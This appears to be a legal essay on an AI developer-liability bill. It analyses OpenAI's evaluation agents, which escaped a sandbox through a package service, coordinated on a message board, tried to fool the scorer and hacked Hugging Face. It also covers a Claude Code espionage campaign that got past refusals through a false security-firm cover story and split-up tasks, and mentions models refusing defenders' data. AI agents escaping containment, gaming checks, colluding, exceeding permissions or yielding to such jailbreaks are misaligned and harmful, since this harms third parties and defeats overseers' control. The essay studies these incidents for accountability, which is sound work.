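The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. Each task names a flaw, and the agent has to use it to retrieve a hidden flag. OpenAI's technical report on the incident identifies the two models as GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company also sells, and an unreleased research model trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI had switched off its usual classifiers to measure the models' full ability, and according to its July statement, quoted by ITPro, it had also reduced their refusals.

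The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI ran on its own network. Artifactory could fetch files from outside that network.

Many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw, and OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any model. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. Some probed the package service, noticed other agents using it, and began leaving messages there.

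OpenAI let three outside researchers examine what happened next. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and 13. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model. The agents involved were a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched.

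Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked, although early reports described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's answers. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without solving the tasks. But they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained this way, so they looked for a way to fool it. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had no such check, and the agents could have passed by just submitting the flags.

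On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that someone had exposed online, and shared them on the board. The next day agents used them, along with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to break in. They ran their own commands on 41 production servers, gained administrator-level access to a group of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took some private data and many internal credentials. Hugging Face locked them out on July 13.

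The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms* (2026) reports that the agents also used exposed credentials for four accounts on four services run by other companies. OpenAI says the agents took over a program that a customer was hosting with the cloud company Modal, and used it as a base.

OpenAI did not notice any of this at the time. Hugging Face's own AI-assisted monitoring caught the intrusion, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer. On July 19 an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were breaking into OpenAI's own systems. While cleaning up, they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on July 20 the two companies realized they were investigating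 the same attack. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21.

### Differences between the accounts

The breach happened during evaluation, although accounts differ. OpenAI's own report says that cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7, and the outside investigators also traced the attack to ExploitGym runs. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), which covers an OpenAI talk at the Black Hat security conference, instead says that the company "resumed training" after an outage on July 4. The two are easy to confuse here because the habits behind the breach first appeared in training runs in May, and training sometimes rewarded them. The distinction matters for the safeguards because a hacking test is easier to run offline than much of training is.

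Accounts also differ on the starting date. Forlini (2026) reports that OpenAI's speakers traced the origins to May 7. The technical report describes a failed attempt to reach the internet on May 8 and the first message to other agents on May 12, and lists a stray file that agents wrote to the package service as early as April 20. These are different milestones, so the accounts don't really conflict. Dubach explains in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face corrected its wording about the attack's length. The whole campaign lasted about four and a half days, and the agents spent about two and a half of those inside Hugging Face.

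A more serious problem is that almost everything public about OpenAI's safeguards comes from OpenAI. The outside investigators took no payment and say that OpenAI was forthcoming, but their agreement excluded the question of how well the safeguards worked and let the company redact non-public information. They spent six days on site and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to read the transcripts. They are therefore a poor source on whether OpenAI was careful, though a good one on what the agents did. A court could demand the internal messages and alert records that would fill this gap.

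### What OpenAI knew before the breach

OpenAI was clearly the developer, unless the final definition exempts unreleased models. That exemption would be odd, because Hawley has cited this incident to promote the bill. Krishnan reports that Hawley compared the July breakout to failures that lead to recalls or lawsuits in other industries.

Others contributed to the accident. JFrog had shipped Artifactory with unknown flaws, and ExploitGym included impossible tasks. These contributions might support a claim for a share of the damages, but they don't change who developed the agents.

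The knowledge element counts against OpenAI nearly as strongly, since the company was testing the models' hacking ability when they escaped. Knowledge alone would not make OpenAI liable, which answers the objection its lawyers might raise that this punishes a company for testing.

If Congress required reason to know that an agent was likely to hack *without permission*, the prosecution would rely on the warnings in the table, which come from OpenAI's report.

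| Date (2026) | What agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Reached the internet through the package service | Around this time, an internal team saw forbidden internet access and messages between agents |
| June 26–27 | Took administrator control of the package service and scanned the internal network | Responders traced an alert to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
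| July 4–5 | Overloaded the package service until it failed | Responders found the administrator-level break-in and took the service offline |
| July 6–7 | Tried to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service, and failed at first | OpenAI blocked the known flaws, withdrew a shared credential, told JFrog and restarted the evaluations |
| July 8 | Reached the internet again and built a new message board | The report mentions no alert |
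| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | The report mentions no alert |

By July 5, OpenAI's responders knew that agents had hacked part of its own network without permission. The defense would reply that attacking a package service inside the laboratory is very different from attacking another company. It would also cite OpenAI's account that the leaders responsible for incident response did not appreciate the message board or its significance at the time.

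That last point could backfire, because the responders who investigated the June 27 alert had already linked it to a message board on the package service. Some people at OpenAI therefore knew about the board a week before the outage. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let jurors add together what different employees of a company knew. Other courts have been warier of this approach, particularly for crimes that require criminal intent. The approach seems fair for a "reason to know" standard, because otherwise a company could avoid knowledge by not passing on its own alerts.

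### Were OpenAI's safeguards reasonable?

OpenAI had substantial safeguards. It ran the agents in sandboxes, blocked direct internet access, routed software downloads through an internal service and had a monitoring tool that raised alerts. It also told the agents to use only the intended flaw. OpenAI could truthfully say that the agents got past these safeguards using flaws that even Artifactory's maker did not know about.

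Hindsight could make the incident seem more predictable than it was. One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "an absolutely wild incident" and discussed what had surprised her. A jury should be slow to conclude that OpenAI ought to have predicted details that surprised a specialist in AI risk.

But OpenAI needed only to foresee that agents good at hacking might hack their way out of a test, not to predict a message board with 1,200 users. Evidence of that general danger existed beforehand. BestHub's *Can AI Go Rogue?*, a summary of METR findings that was online by June 1, describes agents that frequently broke their constraints when tasks were hard. Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026) reports that Matt Suiche, an engineer at the security company Tolmo, said after the breach that his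 firm's agents had already achieved similar results without the latest models.

The fairest way to limit hindsight is to judge OpenAI separately at each date, using only what it knew then. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a breach would cost $20 million, and that delaying the test a week to move it fully offline would cost $1 million and cut the risk by 90%. The delay would be worthwhile if the chance of a breach without it were above about 5.6%. If a sensible engineer in April would have put that chance at 1 in 200, the delay would have saved an expected $90,000, which is less than it cost. If the same engineer would have put it at 1 in 10 after the July 5 discovery, the delay would have saved an expected $1.8 million, which is more than it cost.

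OpenAI has a respectable defense for its conduct in the spring. An internal package service was a common way to give programs the software they needed without giving them access to the whole internet. The sandbox had several layers, and the first attempt to escape through the package service failed.

OpenAI's position is weaker for June 27. Staff had traced an alert to agents using the package service to move around the network, and someone decided to let the run continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI could argue that scanning a network is normal in a hacking test and that responders see many harmless alerts. Even so, pausing one evaluation for a day would have been a small burden, and the agents kept administrator-level access for another week.

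The decision to restart on July 7 is the hardest to defend. OpenAI can point out that it took the service offline the day it found the break-in, rebuilt it, fixed the known flaws and reported them to JFrog. The agents' first attempts to get out through the rebuilt service failed, so the repair appeared to work.

A prosecutor would answer that OpenAI had fixed specific holes in a barrier after learning that its agents could find new ones. The service still connected the test environment to the outside world. Agents reached the internet at 00:06 UTC on July 8, about three hours after the earliest run the investigators examined began. They did not enter Hugging Face until July 11, so an alarm on outgoing traffic would have had three days to detect them.

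Several other safeguards were missing or incomplete, and each raises its own argument:

- OpenAI already had monitors that read agents' reasoning, but had concentrated them on internal coding work. It says the system it runs now would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is a damaging admission, though engineers who know what an attack looked like can easily design a monitor that would have caught it.
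- In preliminary experiments, giving the agents the instructions and software from OpenAI's coding product cut their tendency to attack infrastructure by more than a factor of 100. The defense would say that product instructions might hide a model's full ability. But a rule against attacking anything outside the test should not make a model look worse at the test.
- OpenAI could have removed tasks that no model had solved. Ninety-three percent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Still, a task nobody has solved may only be hard, and hard tasks are what a laboratory needs to measure progress.

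A civil plaintiff would also want to tell the jury what OpenAI did afterward. The company first cut off all outgoing connections from its research sandboxes, removed Artifactory from them and required stronger isolation. It shut down the research model and halted training of models derived from it. It is now adding two independent network barriers and extending its monitors to training and evaluation. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are supposed to pause the work. Under the federal rule on later repairs, the plaintiff could not use these changes to prove negligence. But if OpenAI denied that stricter isolation was possible, the plaintiff could use them to show that it was. The defense could reasonably reply that measures a company takes in an emergency may be too costly to keep up all year.

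Some of OpenAI's conduct after July 19 would help it. It told Hugging Face the day after the alert and the public the day after that. But it first tried to stop the runs more than five hours after the alert, and in that time agents read 956 of OpenAI's passwords and other secrets. The delay did not harm Hugging Face, because it had shut the agents out six days earlier, but it does suggest that OpenAI had no quick way to stop a test.

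Disputing causation would not help OpenAI much either. Cutting the package service's link to the outside would have closed the route the agents used. The agents might have found another, as agents this capable often did, but that possibility alone probably wouldn't persuade a jury.

On the public evidence, a civil jury could reasonably find that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate from July 7, and perhaps from June 27. The outcome of a criminal case would be much less certain. If judges required recklessness, prosecutors would have to show that particular people understood the risk to outsiders and went ahead anyway. OpenAI says it believed it had fixed the problem, and nothing published so far contradicts that. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as saying he strongly believed that OpenAI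 had no malicious intent. Lack of malice is not a defense to negligence, but it would matter to a prosecutor deciding whether to bring charges.

### The Claude Code espionage campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted a spying campaign by a group it believed was working for the Chinese state. The attackers had used Claude Code to target about thirty organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them.

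People chose the targets, and Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the campaign, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by value. The attackers had to check its results because it sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as secret.

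Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse this kind of request. The attackers got around this training by telling Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm on defensive tests, and by splitting each attack into small tasks that looked harmless without the wider context.

Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it traced the campaign, closed accounts as it identified them, notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities. It later expanded its detection systems. As with OpenAI, the main account of Anthropic's safeguards comes from the company itself, and some security researchers complained that it had published too little technical detail for others to check its account.

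### Did Anthropic meet the standard?

Anthropic trained the model and built Claude Code, so it would be a developer under almost any definition. The attackers connected Claude Code to their own software and ordinary security tools, which might make them developers of the combined system as well. Anthropic would still be a developer, because Claude Code was already an agent before the attackers modified the setup.

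Anthropic would also lose on the question of knowledge. In August 2025, it had reported that a criminal used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organizations and demand money for it. The company could argue that the spies' campaign was far more automated than anything it had seen, but in the summary of the rule, the knowledge test depends only on whether the agent could hack.

The prosecution's best argument on safeguards is that the attackers' lie was obvious. On this view, a safeguard is inadequate if a customer can get dangerous help by telling a story that the developer doesn't verify. Anthropic did not offer Claude in China, so if the attackers were there, they had presumably evaded its regional restrictions as well. Prosecutors would also ask why the company did not check who its heaviest security users were, and how long the attack had been running before anyone noticed.

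Anthropic has good answers to most of this. Genuine penetration testers tell Claude the same thing, and it is hard to detect a crime from one small part of it. Identity checks might have slowed the attackers, but a state intelligence service can create a front company to pass them.

Blocking all such requests would have hindered defenders too, as later happened in the Hugging Face breach. According to Geo News, Hugging Face's staff used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, to analyze the attack because leading American models refused to process the data. Stricter filters would have made this problem worse, and might not have stopped spies, who could use the same Chinese model.

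Anthropic's monitoring also worked eventually. Anthropic detected the campaign on its own, ended it and warned the victims, whereas OpenAI needed a second round of break-ins to discover what its agents had done to Hugging Face. A jury might still decide that Anthropic should have caught the attackers sooner, particularly after the August case. The most important fact at trial would be how much time passed between the first malicious request and the first account closure.

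Anthropic would also argue that the attackers caused the harm. American courts usually reject this argument when the defendant should have guarded against that kind of crime. For example, a landlord who ignores a broken lock can share liability for a burglary. But a plaintiff would have to show that a better safeguard would have prevented the break-in, and a well-funded spy agency could have switched to another model or used its own hackers.

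Anthropic's defense seems better than OpenAI's, mainly because OpenAI received clear warnings about the same weakness shortly before the breach. This judgment applies only to what was reasonable in September 2025. If spies used the same cover story successfully today, Anthropic would find it much harder to explain why it still worked.

### Which element decides each case

In both cases the safeguards element would probably decide the result, but the jury would be answering quite different questions about it.

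| Element | Hugging Face breach | Claude Code campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI, which also ran the agents | Anthropic, though the attackers ran them and added tools |
| Hacking ability | Beyond dispute | Beyond dispute |
| Knowledge that the agent could hack | Very strong evidence | Very strong evidence |
| Main question on safeguards | Should OpenAI have restarted the test with a link to the outside? | Should Anthropic have seen through the cover story sooner? |
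| Causation | Fairly direct | Doubtful, because the attackers had alternatives |
| Most useful safeguards | Isolation, alarms on outgoing traffic, a fast way to stop a test | Detecting patterns across requests, checking customers, closing accounts quickly |

Small changes in the bill's wording would affect the two cases differently. If Congress limited the rule to agents that hack on their own, Anthropic would escape liability, while OpenAI's position would hardly change. If Congress required the developer to know that an agent was likely to hack without permission, OpenAI could dispute that it knew this, and Anthropic's liability would depend partly on how "without permission" was interpreted. Claude had followed its instructions, but it had no permission from the owners of the computers it attacked.

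The two cases also call for different safeguards, since a sandbox would not have stopped the spies, nor would an identity check have stopped OpenAI's own agents. Speakers at the September hearing described both dangers. 葉 reports that senators heard about agents that escaped their tests, and that Kurt Gaudette of the security firm Dragos told them about a model that had guided an attacker into a water utility's control network.

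The undefined phrase "reasonable safeguards" would have to cover both situations. A judge could instruct the jury to start with how the harm happened, then ask which precautions address that danger and what the developer knew about it at the time. Without that instruction, Anthropic might lose because it had no sandbox on its customers' machines, or OpenAI might win because its public products had excellent filters, even though those filters were switched off during the test.

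## What a company and its executives could face

If a jury found a developer's safeguards unreasonable, the consequences would depend on penalties that the sponsors have not published. According to the summary in MeriTalk, developers would face criminal and civil liability, and the US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to block hacking offenses. The summary gives no prison terms, fines or minimum loss. The CFAA is the obvious source for these, since the bill already uses it for operators.

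### Penalties under the existing hacking law

The table lists the CFAA's maximum sentences for a first conviction under the provisions that most closely match an attack by an agent.

| Offense | Basic maximum | Higher maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information without authorization | 1 year | 5 years, if the aim was profit or another crime or tort, or the information was worth over $5,000 |
| Intentional damage | 1 year | 10 years for serious harm, and up to life if the offender knowingly or recklessly causes a death |
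| Reckless damage | 1 year | 5 years for serious harm |
| Damage and loss, with no mental state required for the damage | 1 year | None for a first offense |

("Serious harm" is shorthand for any of the five factors that allow a civil suit, such as $5,000 in losses within a year, or damage to ten or more computers.)

The offense in the last row best matches a careless developer's conduct, and it carries a maximum sentence of one year. To allow a longer sentence, the sponsors would have to treat a missing safeguard like reckless damage or write a new penalty.

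Under a general federal statute, a company convicted of a felony can be fined up to $500,000 and an individual up to $250,000. These are small sums for a large laboratory, but the court can instead impose a fine of up to twice the victims' loss or twice the offender's gain. If a breach cost its victims $20 million, the fine could reach $40 million. A convicted company could also lose its government contracts, and a judge could put it on probation under an outside monitor.

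A victim who can sue under the CFAA only because of the $5,000 loss can recover economic damages, but nothing for harms such as distress. The threshold can also block civil claims when a swarm of agents causes small losses to many victims. Suppose agents break into 100 unrelated companies and each company spends $1,000 cleaning up. Federal prosecutors can add up losses from a related course of conduct, so they could count $100,000, but none of the companies could sue on the basis of its own loss.

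The injunction power is the clearest addition in the summary. The CFAA now lets only people who have suffered damage or loss seek an injunction. With the new power, an attorney general might be able to stop a dangerous test before anyone was hurt, if the power covers careless developers at all.

### How a company commits a crime

Courts treat an employee's state of mind as the company's, since a company has no mind of its own. The Supreme Court approved this approach for federal crimes in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), a case about illegal rebates to sugar shippers. It reasoned that companies handled most interstate business, and that nobody could control their abuses if they were immune from prosecution.

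A company can be guilty of a crime even if the employee who committed it disobeyed orders. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a purchasing agent at a hotel in Portland, Oregon, threatened to stop buying from a supplier that would not contribute to a local association. The Ninth Circuit upheld Hilton's antitrust conviction even though the threat was against company policy and the agent's superiors had told him not to make it.

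At first sight, that looks bad for OpenAI, which had also told its agents to exploit only the intended flaw. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), a complaint against the company quotes agents' reasoning that their conduct was "out of scope and unethical". Prosecutors would have presented a statement like that from a Hilton employee to the jury as evidence.

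However, the purchasing agent was a person whose guilty mind could be attributed to the company, while an AI agent is legally only a tool. A court could treat a model's written reasoning as the company's knowledge. That would be a large step in a criminal case without instructions from Congress, particularly since such reasoning may not reflect why the model acted.

Under the developer rule, the crime would be a human omission, so prosecutors would no longer need to prove that the agent had a guilty mind. They would look instead at the people who connected the test network, dismissed the alert or restarted the run.

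Holding the company liable would still be difficult if no single employee did much wrong. One engineer may have seen the alert and another may have known about the network connection, without either knowing both facts. The court in *Bank of New England* let jurors combine what different employees knew, but not every court would. The Act should say that the duty to have safeguards belongs to the company, so that a jury can judge the company's conduct as a whole. Otherwise, a company could protect itself by dividing responsibility among enough employees.

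Many large companies avoid conviction through a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors eventually drop the charges if the company pays and reforms. That seems a likely outcome here. An agreement that required specific alarms and isolation would probably do more good than a $500,000 fine.

### Would the heads of AI companies go to prison?

Murphy said the bill would force the heads of big AI companies to "develop responsibly or face prison time". The summary mentions developers but not executives. An executive who personally ordered staff to remove a safeguard might be guilty as a participant. Murphy's statement is much more ambitious if it also covers executives who merely ran a company with bad safeguards.

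Prosecutors can sometimes use the responsible-corporate-officer doctrine to convict executives who took no personal part in an offense. The doctrine began with *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Joseph Dotterweich ran a Buffalo company that bought drugs from manufacturers, repackaged them, and shipped some that were adulterated or misbranded. He had no personal part in the shipments, but the Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four because he had a "responsible share" in the business that broke the law.

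*United States v. Park* (1975) explains what the doctrine requires. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse, wrote to him, and found rodents again a few months later. Park said he had delegated the matter to people he trusted. Prosecutors answered that he already knew this system was unreliable, because he had received a similar warning about a warehouse in Philadelphia.

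The Court upheld the conviction. It was enough that Park's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he failed to do so. An officer can argue in defense that he was "powerless" to prevent the violation. Park was fined $50 on each of five counts.

Prison is possible, though. Austin and Peter DeCoster, two executives of an Iowa egg company, were each sentenced to three months after the company's eggs caused a salmonella outbreak. The Eighth Circuit upheld the sentences in 2016. One judge in the majority thought the doctrine required at least negligence, and a third judge dissented.

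*Park* would apply closely to the chief executive of an AI laboratory. A chief executive can almost always order a test to stop, so claiming to have been "powerless" to prevent a violation would be a poor defense. After one agent breaks out, the executive has also been warned of the problem, as Park was by the FDA's letter about unsanitary conditions in a company warehouse.

But there are good reasons to doubt that courts would extend the doctrine to the developer rule:

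- The food and drug law makes a first offense of this kind a misdemeanor and requires no guilty mind. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), a gun case, the Supreme Court treated a possible ten-year sentence as a reason to require one.
- *Dotterweich* relied on the special danger of products that customers cannot check for themselves. Hacking is dangerous too, but Congress wrote the CFAA mainly for intruders, and it contains nothing like a food company's detailed duties.
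- A warehouse manager can recognize rat droppings. Whether a monitor is good enough is a question on which experts disagree.
- Congress knows how to include executives when it wants to. The criminal part of the Clean Water Act expressly covers "any responsible corporate officer", and the CFAA has no such phrase.

The doctrine also does not relieve prosecutors of proving any mental state that the statute requires. In *United States v. MacDonald & Watson Waste Oil Co.* (1991), the First Circuit overturned the conviction of a waste company's president because the jury could have treated his position and his belief that illegal shipments had happened before as proof that he knew about the shipments in question.

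The knowledge requirement would give AI executives limited protection. As summarized, the developer rule requires knowledge of what the agent can do, and press releases in which chief executives announce those capabilities would be evidence of that knowledge. Executives would be better protected if a judge followed *Ruan* and also required a guilty mind about the safeguards.

Murphy's statement is probably too strong for the bill as summarized. The sponsors could make his statement more accurate by naming responsible officers in the text. They would then face a trade-off, because a one-year maximum sentence would probably reach more executives than a ten-year one.

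### Must the missing safeguard have caused the hack?

The summary does not mention causation. If prosecutors could charge a developer before any hack, they would not have to prove what caused one. For damages claims, though, the new bill would probably need a causation requirement like the one in Hawley's earlier AI LEAD Act, which would make developers liable when a lack of reasonable care is "a proximate cause" of harm, as Reason quotes it.

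Courts usually ask first whether the harm would have happened anyway, including in criminal cases where the offense depends on a result. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court reversed a dealer's conviction for distributing heroin resulting in death, because the user had taken several drugs and experts could not say he would have lived without the heroin.

A civil plaintiff has to show that the missing safeguard would more likely than not have stopped the attack. This test can give strange results when a safeguard works only some of the time. Suppose the only evidence is the average share of attacks that a missing monitor would catch. If that share is 40%, every victim loses, although the monitor would have saved 40 in every 100. If it is 60%, every victim wins, including the 40 in every 100 it would not have helped.

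Some states handle a similar problem in medical cases by letting courts award patients damages for a lost chance of recovery. Under that approach, if the missing monitor had a 40% chance of catching the attack, a victim who lost $1 million would get $400,000. Prosecutors have no such option and must prove causation beyond a reasonable doubt. Even if the monitor catches 90% of attacks, the defense can argue that this attack would have been among the 10% it misses.

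Logs can provide much better evidence of causation than averages. A laboratory with a full record of an attack can run that record through the monitor it should have had and see whether an alarm goes off. OpenAI's admission that its current system would have given more than a day's warning is close to this kind of evidence. A developer with no logs would benefit from the uncertainty, which seems perverse. Congress could fix that by presuming causation when a developer failed to keep logs.

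When even the best available safeguard would not have stopped the hack, its absence did not cause the hack, and a damages claim based on its absence should fail. The plaintiff could still argue that the developer should have kept the agent offline or not run it at all. Either would certainly have prevented the hack, so the question would again be whether such a drastic precaution was reasonable.

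A developer should not be able to use one omission to excuse another. For example, a laboratory with no alarm and nobody on duty at night could argue that an alarm would not have helped because nobody was there to hear it, and that a night engineer would not have helped because there was no alarm. A court should ask what would have happened if the laboratory had taken all the reasonable precautions.

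When a criminal misuses an agent, the developer can also argue that the criminal caused the harm. OpenAI is already making a version of this argument in suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, where the accused gunman had used ChatGPT before the attack. It argues that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). In late November it asked a federal court to dismiss amended versions of the suits (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). A win would help developers less in cases about agents, because an agent that carries out most of an attack, as Claude did for the spies in 2025, has done far more than supply facts.

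### What victims can already do

A company that an agent has hacked can sue without waiting for Congress. Each of the available claims has a weakness.

| Claim | What the plaintiff has to show | Main difficulty after an agent's hack |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Carelessness that caused the harm | Many states restrict claims for purely financial loss |
| Product liability | A defective product that caused harm | Courts may not treat an agent as a product, and financial loss is again a problem |
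| State hacking law | Usually knowing or intentional access | The company may not have known |
| Consumer protection | An unfair or deceptive practice | The hacked company is often not a customer |

Negligence law often limits claims for purely financial loss. If an agent crashes a hospital's systems and a patient is injured, the patient can bring an ordinary negligence claim. If it breaks into a software company that then spends $300,000 on investigators, many courts would hesitate to allow a negligence claim, because nobody was hurt and no physical property was damaged. Exceptions vary by state.

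Dickinson Wright cites *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company proceed. But OpenAI argues in the Florida State cases that ChatGPT is not a product.

California's hacking law is easier for victims to use than the CFAA. It covers anyone who knowingly and without permission "causes to be accessed" a computer, and the owner can sue even if its losses are below $5,000. Hugging Face is the natural plaintiff but has indicated it will not take legal action. Nvidia agreed in September to buy it, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026).

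### The LASST suit and the autonomy defense

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI on September 29. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, said it was important that "somebody do it". LASST does not believe that any AI agent has hacked its computers, so it could not sue directly under the hacking law. It sued instead under California's Unfair Competition Law, which treats a violation of another law as an unfair business practice.

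LASST still has to show that it lost money or property. It claims that its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the breach. In 2023 the California Supreme Court allowed a similar claim, letting a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna based on staff time it had spent responding to an Aetna policy. But that policy directly affected the association's members, whereas the breach affected Hugging Face and LASST chose to respond to it.

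Knowledge is the harder element to prove, since OpenAI says it did not notice the attack at the time. LASST relies partly on California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code and bars OpenAI from arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm".

The section prevents OpenAI from arguing that it is not responsible because the agents did it. The plaintiff must still prove every part of the case, and as Baker McKenzie explains, defendants can still bring evidence on causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. OpenAI can apparently still argue that it did not know, which may be a sufficient defense under a law that punishes knowing access. The section would help a plaintiff much more in a negligence case, where ignorance is a weaker excuse.

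LASST is seeking a court order, and no damages. The order would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing other people's computers, either itself or through its agents. Because of the word "knowingly", the July breach might not have violated such an order if OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports that LASST also wants changes to OpenAI's development practices. Those changes would matter more than the ban on knowing access.

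OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". It was still fighting the case in November, and no ruling seems to have followed.

### The Florida and California suits

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, before the Hugging Face breach. The suit was mainly about ChatGPT's effects on users, including children. On September 28, Uthmeier cited the hacks when he asked for a temporary injunction. Among other things, he wants to stop OpenAI from developing any new model without safeguards and approval from an independent third party.

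According to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*, Uthmeier argues that the state need only show it is likely to win, without proving irreparable harm. But a ban on developing models is a very large remedy for a claim about misleading consumers. The request was still pending when FOX 13 published *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*, and Hindustan Times' October article *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* mentions no ruling.

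Texas has also sued Altman personally, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. That case and Florida's are civil, so neither could send him to prison.

California's own suit is much closer to the developer rule. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed it on November 16, alleging that OpenAI developed advanced models without necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety. Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, writes that two of the suit's core questions are whether the incident was foreseeable and whether OpenAI should have taken more precautions. A jury would face much the same questions under the Hawley-Murphy bill.

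Bonta says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Under *The T.J. Hooper*, that reply would not be a complete defense in a negligence case.

The state wants court-ordered changes, OpenAI's profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, each defendant would owe only $200,000 in penalties. The claim that OpenAI made misleading statements about its safeguards could lead to far larger penalties. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million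 in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, after the trial judge had counted individual marketing communications as violations.

Bonta's other claim is public nuisance, meaning conduct that unreasonably interferes with the community. California courts have used this claim to make paint companies pay to remove lead paint from homes, after proof that the companies had known it was dangerous. Hacking by agents is a much newer kind of nuisance, and no court has ruled on Bonta's claim.

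### What the new rule would add

The new rule's biggest addition would be criminal liability. The suits by LASST, Florida and California can lead to orders and payments, but not to convictions. The rule would cover reckless developers whom the CFAA does not cover, even if judges interpreted the rule to require recklessness.

A federal claim could spare victims from having to prove knowing access and from state limits on recovering financial losses. It would also give companies in states with weak laws the same claim as companies in California. But the sponsors have not confirmed that private victims could sue, and other bills focus more directly on compensation. The AI LEAD Act would let private parties and attorneys general sue over defective AI systems, according to a one-page description on the Senate Judiciary Committee website. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*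 that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

The rule would add less to the powers of a determined state attorney general. Bonta is already asking a judge to order better safeguards, without relying on a federal statute or having Hugging Face as a plaintiff. If he wins, other states with similar laws could bring similar cases long before Congress passes the bill.

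## Whether the rule would make AI agents safer

Hawley and Murphy want the developer rule to prevent hacks as well as punish them. According to MeriTalk, Hawley said it would give AI companies "every incentive to keep their products safe". The argument has three premises: developers can reduce hacking by their agents, they now bear too little of its cost, and liability would make them take more care. There is good evidence that developers can reduce hacking, but much less evidence that liability would make them do it.

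### Can developers reduce hacking?

Safeguards can reduce hacking that nobody asked for. In Anthropic's tests, written rules alone cut attempts to leave the sandbox by at least 68%. Checking that test machines were offline would probably have prevented the company's four known intrusions.

Supervision is harder. According to Krishnan, Chris Painter of METR told senators that agents do too much, too fast, for people to watch them in detail, so companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. These monitors may miss the same things as the agents they watch. But many useful precautions need no supervision, such as running tests on a machine with no route to the internet.

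Developers have less control over misuse, because attackers can switch to another company's model. Better safeguards would stop some attackers but only inconvenience others.

### Do developers bear too little of the cost?

Suppose a safeguard that costs $2 million a year would prevent an average of $4 million a year in harm to strangers and save the developer $500,000 in cleanup costs and lost business. The safeguard is well worth buying for society as a whole, but a developer that considers only its own losses will not buy it.

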